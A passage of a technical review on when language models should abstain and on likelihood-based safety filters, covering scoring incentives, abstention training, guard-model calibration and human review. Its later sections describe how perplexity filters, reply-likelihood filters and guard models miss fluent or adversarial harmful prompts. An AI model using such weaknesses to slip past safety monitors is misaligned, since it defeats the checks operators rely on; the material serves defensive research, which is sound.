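The intervention shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but the 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper measures the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so this difference nearly determines its choice by definition. The direction could partly represent a readiness to pick the abstention option, and not just a belief about being right. Steering also did little to improve Gemma's selection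 of which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 59.2% when steering left it answering a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

In a last experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. According to the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

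threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. For a model that followed the instruction, the threshold at this point would equal the confidence. For GPT-4o, a confidence of 80% corresponded to a threshold of only 46%, and full confidence to one of 82%. With a stated threshold of 90%, it would therefore abstain more often than not even when certain. The multiplier varied from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o. Gemma also hardly abstained at all with the original wording until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

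### Why tests reward guessing

One explanation for poor abstention is that developers select models using tests that penalize it. Most benchmarks are marked like ordinary exams, so guessing is always a better strategy than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that signals its doubts honestly will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements will not change this as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

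On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

Their remedy is to state the scoring in the prompt. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive and is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

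The paper tests how this affects the choice between a plain model and a system that generates two answers with the same model and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt left out the scoring rule, the check lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. When the prompt included the rule, the check improved both measures, because a system told never to abstain could use its second answer to pick the better of the two. The pattern was similar for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

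All four plain models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalty for an error was 3 and 9 points respectively. They would have scored zero by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Naming the option matters more than the threshold

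A model can abstain more often under a stated rule without applying the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two by testing four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three successive stages of tuning, for 12 versions in total. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Each prompt stated the abstention reward t, and some added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows abstention rates for the four finished models, the average of all 12 versions, and two larger models.

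| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With the extra line, t = 0.5 | With the extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

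At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it made almost no difference with the line and lowered abstention by 5.5 points without it. If a model's beliefs are fixed and it declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline that question at any higher threshold. The 12 versions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst broke it on 40.1%.

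The models might have failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right, so Moon supplied it. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct (70%, for example), and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon's measure is 1 if the choice follows the threshold exactly and 0 if it ignores it. The average was 0.037. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, so they could use a supplied probability, but the table shows that without one, their decisions about their own answers hardly changed.

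These results are compatible with those for GPT-4o, because confidence can influence which questions a model declines even if the model sets its cut-off in the wrong place or ignores the stated one. Model size probably matters too, since the frontier models did respond to the threshold. The prompt probably also matters, since Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently before deciding, while Moon's models had to compare their confidence with the threshold unprompted.

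Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Moon first corrected this probability using questions with known answers. The system answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas models given the extra line answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The system scored clearly higher than those models at t = 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 could have been chance. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the system answered too many questions at 0.75 and scored below one that always abstains.

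### Prompting with stated rewards

Careful prompting can work better than a bare rule. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the points for each outcome, and give it five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

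The next table compares I-CALM on PopQA with a threshold on stated confidence that accepts the same share of answers. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the announced points.

| Model | Share answered | Error rate, I-CALM | Error rate, threshold on stated confidence | Points per question, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.37 |
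| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 0.21 |

I-CALM chose when to abstain better than the threshold did for Llama, slightly better for Gemini and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality (the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld). Most of that average comes from Llama, which gained 78%, while Gemini gained 16% and GPT-5 mini lost 8%. All three models scored below the 0.40 points per question they would have got by always abstaining.

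All three elements contributed for GPT-5 mini. Without the announced points, it answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and was worse at choosing which questions to abstain on.

The most informative test used extreme payoffs and left out the principles. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should raise the confidence needed to answer from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini's error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. With that reward a model should never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before. Stated rewards move models in the right direction, but the models don't calculate when those rewards make answering worthwhile.

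### Questions with no answer

Every question in these experiments had a right answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses unanswerable questions instead, and Moon notes that it includes results across the tuning stages of Tulu 3. Its main conclusion is its subtitle, *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. One likely reason, based on the incentive argument, is that much reasoning training rewards only a correct final answer, so like an ordinary exam it gives a model no credit for recognising that a question has no answer.

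Moon cites a newer study, by Kim and Jung (2026), whose results agree with those of the scoring-rule experiments. On multiple-choice questions with no valid option, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty for a wrong choice.

### Does a trained abstainer abstain better?

Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for "I don't know". A model trained this way often makes fewer errors than it did before training, but this may be because it can answer more questions correctly, because it is better at abstaining when it would be wrong, or just because it abstains more often.

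Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these causes. They first remove the effect of abstaining more. If a trained model answers 70% of the questions, they set an outside threshold on the original model so that it also answers 70%, and then compare error rates. At a coverage of c, the error rate among the answers splits exactly into three terms:

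selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. An outside threshold doesn't change the answers, so its G_ans is zero and it can lower the error rate only through G_dis.

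For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, putting the paper's values into the formula gives an r₀ of about 39.8% and shows that TruthRL answers 72.7% of questions.

| What decides | Withheld questions the original model got wrong | Gain from better answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 43.8% | 0 | 38.3% |
| P(True) | 75.4% | 0 | 26.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 86.8% | 0 | 22.1% |
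| TruthRL | 86.2% | 6.1 points | 16.2% |

TruthRL has the lowest error rate, but its whole advantage over semantic entropy comes from better answers, because it was no better at choosing which questions to abstain on. The result is much the same on average across three models and three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA and questions people had typed into Google). Of the questions each method abstained on, the original model had answered 59.5% wrong for log-probability, 74.8% for P(True), 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's gain from better answers averaged 5.1 points.

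The figure for log-probability is worse than it sounds. The paper's numbers imply that the original models got about 55% of all the questions wrong, so withholding questions at random would have scored about 55%. This poor result applies to only one version of likelihood, the average log-probability of the final answer's tokens after the model has reasoned in writing and may already have settled on its answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the sequence likelihood of a direct answer, which did well in other experiments.

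G_dis also counts a trained model's abstention as a success if the original model got the question wrong, even if training has since taught the model the answer. Nobody can check whether it has, because the trained model gave no answer to grade.

### Train for accuracy, then select

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a separate abstention threshold should match it. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS. They train the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fit a correctness probe to the trained model's activations and withhold the answers the probe scores lowest. The table gives average error rates over the same nine combinations of model and dataset. In each row, every method answers the same share of questions as the trained abstainer. R-Tuning teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure"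 to its answers, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning variant that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

| Trained abstainer | Its error rate | Original model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
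| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the original model with no further training. TruthRL did better than that probe. TAPS with a probe did better than TruthRL by an average of 1.5 points and scored higher in 17 of 27 comparisons, but this lead comes from one model, Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before it answers. TAPS was 5.1 points better on Qwen3 8B and 0.3 points worse on the other two models, so the safer conclusion is that TAPS and TruthRL are about equally good at a given coverage.

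Training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine cases, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals. Most changes in AUROC were modest for the two Qwen models. For Llama 3.1 8B, log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at picking out errors. The probe remained effective because the researchers refitted it after training. Even with weaker signals, the area under the risk–coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 cases, because it also depends on how many errors the model makes overall.

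Preference tuning seems to damage the ranking less, at least on multiple-choice questions. Moon compared single-letter answers from four open models before and after this stage. Overconfidence rose in all four, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. After a separate temperature correction for each version, the two versions of each model differed by at most 0.015 in calibration error and 0.016 in AUROC, so preference tuning had mostly inflated the probabilities and left their order nearly intact.

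### Control over how often the model answers

A designer can change how many questions a system answers at any time by adjusting an outside threshold. A model trained to abstain has one answer rate, and training it with a different reward does not reliably change that rate. Under TruthRL's rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 25% to 75% and make the model answer far fewer questions. In eight of the nine cases, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46%.

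Zhang and colleagues found one abrupt change. When abstaining scored −1, the same as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 they abstained far more often, and raising the score further had little consistent effect. Similarly, when GPT-5 mini was told the points, a reward for abstaining affected its behavior much more than the penalty for an error.

Moon tried to train a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. With training at four thresholds, the share answered fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions were fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 to about 93%.

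### The case for abstention training

A model trained to abstain needs only one pass and no separate scorer. Semantic entropy needs extra samples, and a probe needs the model's activations, which customers of a closed model cannot see. A trained model can also give a reason for abstaining. Asking "Which Adam do you mean?" helps a user more than a blank reply from a system whose confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.7. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the abstention, but the user can still act on it.

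Training may also improve the decision itself. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a specific penalty beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. In Moon's own experiments, training Qwen2.5 7B to follow thresholds raised its score at an unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, although this was a single run on 500 questions.

The comparison with TAPS also doesn't cover every reason to abstain. It used only questions that have answers, and the accuracy reward counts "I don't know" as an error, so it trains a model to answer even when a question has no answer. A probe fitted only on answerable questions may not distinguish them from unanswerable ones.

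The two approaches also work together. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3 8B and withheld the least confident of the answers the model chose to give. On PopQA and the Google questions, this combination sometimes beat TAPS when the system answered few questions, but TAPS did better when the system answered more. The probe can only remove answers, so answering more questions than TruthRL does requires starting from a model that answers them.

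## Four ways to use likelihood as a safety filter, and how each tests

A confidence threshold withholds answers that are probably wrong, but a harmful answer can be right. A system that relied only on this threshold would release a working recipe for a poison and withhold an incorrect one.

Some safety filters calculate the probability of the user's prompt, the model's reply, a second model's verdict, or a text conditional on the label "safe" or "unsafe". Each filter has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags, and a miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through.

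### The likelihood of the prompt

A perplexity filter flags prompts that a language model finds improbable. Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-normalised likelihood, so a prompt whose tokens have a geometric mean likelihood of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. The prompt passes if

−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ < T

where n is the number of tokens, pᵢ is the likelihood of token i and T is the threshold. The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity.

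Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such filters on five chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to catch adversarial text produced by an automated search, which usually reads as gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design.

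The filter caught nearly all the gibberish. It also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model. A version that checked the prompt in chunks of ten tokens flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high to justify rejecting every flagged prompt, but they suggest that a system could send flagged prompts to other checks.

A perplexity filter lets fluent harmful requests pass because they are not improbable. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports no detections in 3,000 tests of such a filter on these requests. The filter may also flag harmless text that is improbable, such as a column of part numbers. Perplexity measures how ordinary the wording is, which may help detect one kind of tampering but has no general connection with harm.

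### The likelihood of the model's own reply

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, withheld replies to which the model assigned low probability. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, the instruction-tuned Vicuna, and Meta's RLHF version. The prompts came from AttaQ and AutoDAN, two datasets designed to draw harmful replies from models. They labeled each reply safe or unsafe using a keyword search for phrases typical of refusals.

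The table shows how often each version replied safely, and how well the sequence likelihood of its replies separated safe ones from unsafe ones.

| Version | AttaQ: safe replies | AttaQ: AUROC | AutoDAN: safe replies | AutoDAN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.4% | 0.43 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| Instruction-tuned | 54.1% | 0.44 | 11.5% | 0.68 |
| RLHF | 92.1% | 0.78 | 92.5% | 0.99 |

The method worked well only for the RLHF version. Withholding the least likely 10% of its replies raised the share of safe replies from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN. For every 1,000 replies, that works out to withholding about 35 of the 79 unsafe ones on AttaQ, along with 65 safe ones, and about 70 of the 75 unsafe ones on AutoDAN.

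#### Why it could work

Safety training gives a model a lot of practice at refusing, usually in a few standard phrases. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentrates the model's probability on those phrases. A harmful reply to a similar request is less familiar, so the model is less certain of each next token. They measured the average entropy per token in four models' replies to 1,000 adversarial prompts.

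| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.72 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's effect sizes, assuming the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The gap exists in all four models, but many harmful replies still have confidence scores as high as a refusal's.

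Shen and colleagues also used the gap for training. They rewarded each model for low-entropy replies to 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, without labelling any reply as safe or harmful. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 84.3% of adversarial prompts before this training and 99.1% afterwards. The method works only if the starting model already refuses most harmful requests and does so confidently.

#### Why it might not carry over

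In the Llama 2 experiment, every prompt was malicious, so a safe reply was nearly always a refusal, and the likelihood had to separate refusals from other replies. A deployed system also receives harmless requests, and safe replies to those, such as a long story or unusual advice, can have a low likelihood too. The experiment cannot show how many of these replies the filter would withhold. Tomani and colleagues report that the filter could catch 99% of unsafe AutoDAN replies with 10% "falsely refused", but those false refusals were also replies to malicious prompts.

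Length may explain part of the result. The study did not normalise the log-likelihoods for length, and refusals tend to be short, so the filter could separate them from long answers even if confidence per token were the same. Shen and colleagues averaged over tokens, so length alone cannot explain the gap they found.

The results also depend on how the replies are labelled. A keyword search defined which replies were safe, so the same search could have separated them perfectly without likelihood. When the researchers relabelled the AttaQ replies with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, the AUROC of sequence likelihood rose from 0.78 to 0.98 and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52.

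A more basic difficulty is that a model may readily give a harmful answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) distinguishes a model's judgment that a request is harmful from its plan to refuse. The paper's example of a score that reflects only the plan is the probability that a reply will begin with one of eight typical refusal openings.

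This score can catch harmful requests that the model happens to answer. For example, a filter with a 40% threshold catches a request that the model had a 45% chance of refusing, even if the model answered it. But the filter will miss a request that the model had only a 1% chance of refusing, however harmful the request is.

Mishra and colleagues test whether a score reflects a model's own decisions or only the prompt by looking at prompts that one model refuses and another answers. A score that depended only on the prompt would be the same for both models, so it could not match both decisions. Their statistic is 0 for such a score and 1 when the refusals themselves are used as the score. For the refusal probability, it was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another, so the probability partly reflected each model's own decisions.

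Across 15 models, the models' own refusals caught 32% of reworded harmful prompts. Classifiers using the models' activations just before the reply caught 44% at the same false-alarm rate. But this gain also tracked the models' refusal decisions, and part of it came from replies that refused or hedged in words that the keyword search for refusals missed. Classifiers using the activations at the end of the user's request were largely independent of those decisions but caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

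#### Learning what the probabilities mean

A second model can still learn to judge safety from the probabilities in a reply. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to estimate, from the first few tokens of a reply, the chance that the finished reply would be unsafe. Its input was the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities. For each opening, they sampled 16 complete replies and used a judge model to label each one. The training target was the fraction labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe replies out of 16 gave a target of 0.25.

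For replies from Qwen3 8B to one set of prompts, ProbGuard's ECE was 0.0249, against 0.0979 for the best of 13 other methods. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the other methods were not trained to predict how an unfinished reply would end. The test also measured agreement with the judge model that had supplied the training targets, so it would not reveal that judge's mistakes. ProbGuard's training on examples labelled for safety determined how much a low token probability counted, and whether it counted towards a safe or an unsafe rating.

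### The verdict probability of a guard model

A guard model is a language model trained to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. It writes its label as a token, so its verdict has a probability. The usual calculation takes the logits of the two label tokens, z_safe and z_unsafe, and ignores all other tokens:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and all other tokens a combined 0.20, the verdict probability of "unsafe" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Because the verdict is a single token with two permitted labels, its wording and length cannot distort the score. This probability comes from training on examples of harm, unlike the likelihood of a prompt or a reply.

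*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. All nine could label replies, and six could also label prompts. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4% (0.144 on the scale used earlier), and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% on both tasks.

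Calibration varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and the original Llama Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%. Checking a guard on one dataset therefore reveals little about its calibration on another. On the prompts for which the paper plots confidence, three of four guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, and Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident.

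The best-known result is for adversarial prompts, on which WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence explains at most 13.4 points of the ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Most of the ECE must then come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A system that blocked only prompts flagged with high confidence might therefore let through many harmful prompts that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

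Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from one model and 39.4% on replies from another, although some of these sets of replies were small. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a text can also change a guard's score, especially if the guard is small.

#### When the prompt influences the verdict on a reply

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard on replies that consisted of a single space, which are harmless whatever the user asked for. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. The other two versions behaved similarly. The guards' scores depended partly on the prompt when they should have depended on the reply, so the guards may flag a proper refusal because of the request before it.

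Guards also favoured one label when the prompt was blank. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, while one version of the Aegis guard gave it 29.4%. Contextual calibration is meant to correct this bias by dividing each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescaling. On prompts, it lowered average ECE by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for five guards but raised it by 9.7 for WildGuard.

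Temperature scaling worked better on replies, where it lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for each of eight guards but raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge. With only two labels, neither method changes the ranking of the verdicts.

### A likelihood ratio

A guard model can also estimate how probable the text is given the label "unsafe", rather than how probable the label is given the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard on this principle in *Safety Reconstructed*.

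Bayes' rule connects the two questions. For a text x,

P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe)] × [P(unsafe) / P(safe)]

The last factor is the ratio of unsafe to safe texts before anyone reads x. LLaDA-Guard assumes that it is 1. The score is the logarithm of the remaining ratio,

s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

and solving for the probability gives

P(unsafe | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

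Suppose a text has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under "unsafe" and 10⁻⁴² under "safe". The ratio is 100, s is 4.6 and the probability that the text is unsafe is 99%. A much stranger text might have a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ under both labels. Its ratio is 1, so its wording gives no evidence about whether it is safe, but a perplexity filter would be more likely to flag it than the first text.

The assumption of equal shares matters when a system uses the probability directly. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, a ratio of 100 raises the probability to about 50%, rather than the 99% that equal shares would give. Correcting for the actual share adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking doesn't change.

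#### What the Neyman–Pearson result guarantees

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the lowest miss rate. The following example, with invented figures and only a few possible texts, shows why.

| Text | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
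| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Flagging a text adds its probability under "safe" to the false-alarm rate and its probability under "unsafe" to the share of unsafe texts caught. If false alarms are limited to 15%, the best choice is to flag A and B, the texts with the highest ratios, which catches 80% of unsafe texts. A perplexity filter instead flags the least probable texts first. If half of all texts are unsafe, it would flag C and B, which produces the same 15% of false alarms but catches only 40% of unsafe texts.

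The theorem assumes that the two probabilities are the true ones. It also gives no reason to prefer this method to an exact verdict probability, P(unsafe | x), which would rise and fall with the ratio, so a threshold on either would flag the same texts. In practice, the choice depends on which of the two a real model estimates better.

LLaDA-Guard can only approximate the probabilities. It uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The guard places the label "unsafe" beside the text, hides 15% of the tokens at random, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. It scales this sum up to the length of the whole text and averages the result over three random choices of tokens. Then it does the same with the label "safe" and subtracts.

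When the guard classifies a reply, it hides tokens in the reply but not in the prompt. Each total estimates a lower bound on a log-likelihood, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference between the log-likelihoods. Training also adjusts the model so that this difference predicts the right label, so the result is partly a trained classifier's score.

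#### How LLaDA-Guard compares

The next table compares LLaDA-Guard with three guards that use verdict tokens. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, while F1 measures its verdicts at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Both are averages over six datasets, and ECE is an average over seven. The last column shows how often each guard passed harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

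| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Suspicious-looking but harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 0.0875 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 0.1384 | 80.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 0.1091 | 77.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0.0951 | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of all 13 guards in the study. Llama Guard 3 came close, but Qwen3Guard's ECE was much higher. Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard, but its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 were worse. The contrast was sharpest on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, where Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC (89.8% vs. 84.5%) but a lower F1 (68.9% vs. 77.6%). LLaDA-Guard would therefore be better for a designer who had to use the probabilities as they stood, though one with labelled examples could move Qwen3Guard's threshold and might then get better results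 from it.

Lek and colleagues used the same trained weights to predict a verdict token directly, to separate the effect of the method from that of the underlying model. On five datasets, the likelihood ratio had an average F1 4.1 points higher and an AUPRC 2.8 points higher. This comparison favours the ratio because the weights were trained for it and not for verdict tokens. A fairer test would train two copies of the model, one for each method.

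The ratio also reduced how much the prompt influenced verdicts on replies. The researchers attached 250 safe replies first to safe prompts, then to unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 6.0 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3, 30.8 for WildGuard and 42.4 for Qwen3Guard. But ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging replies, showed almost no rise, so a guard can avoid this problem without a likelihood ratio.

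LLaDA-Guard scores each of two labels with three choices of hidden tokens, so it needs six passes, while a guard that outputs a verdict token usually needs one. The passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation, and this may be too much computation for a service that checks every message. The main tests used English text and two labels, so they don't show how well the guard would work in other languages or under a company's own policy.

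The likelihood of a prompt therefore does not generally indicate harm. The likelihood of a reply does so only when the model has learned to refuse harmful requests and assigns refusals a higher likelihood than compliant replies. Verdict probabilities and likelihood ratios relate directly to safety because both are derived from examples labelled as safe or unsafe, but any mistakes in those labels affect them too. A probability of 0.9 from either should be checked on the kind of text the filter will receive.

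## Misses, false alarms and human review in safety filtering

A safety filter needs a rule for acting on the guard model's probability. Most filters can let a message through, block it, or pass the decision to a person or a stronger model. Because there are three outcomes, "coverage" can mean either the share of user requests that get an answer or the share of decisions that the filter makes without review.

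Suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests. It passes 930, blocks 50 and sends 20 to a reviewer, who releases 15 of them. The filter handled 980 requests (98%) without review, and users got answers to 945 (94.5%). Calling the first share "coverage" and the second the "answer rate" keeps them distinct. Sending more requests to review lowers coverage, but it can raise the answer rate if reviewers release requests that the filter would have blocked.

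### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. The table shows what happens at two false-alarm rates, and with a filter that never flags anything. (The figures are invented, but the two rates are close to those of real systems described below.)

| Filter | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of all decisions that are wrong |
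|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false alarms | 95 | about 4,000 | 2.3% | 0.40% |
| 0.05% false alarms | 95 | about 500 | 16% | 0.05% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | none made | 0.01% |

The last column combines misses and false alarms into one error rate, and the useless filter scores best of the three. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so the combined rate depends almost entirely on false alarms. It would hardly change if the filter missed all 100 harmful messages instead of five. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate error rates.

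The false-alarm rate also determines how much work human reviewers have. If a person checks every flag and each check takes two minutes, the first filter creates about 137 hours of work and the second about 20, and both find the same 95 messages.

Reviewers who see only flagged messages never see a miss. Checking a random sample of the rest would probably not reveal one either, because a sample of 10,000 unflagged messages has only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five misses. To estimate a miss rate, a designer needs a separate collection of harmful examples, which may not resemble the harmful messages that users send.

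### Which cases should a reviewer see?

Chow's rule extends to three options. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 100 and a review 0.2, and reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, the expected loss is 100p for passing it, 1 − p for blocking it and 0.2 for reviewing it. To minimize expected loss, the filter should pass the message when p is below 0.002, block it when p is above 0.8, and send everything in between to review.

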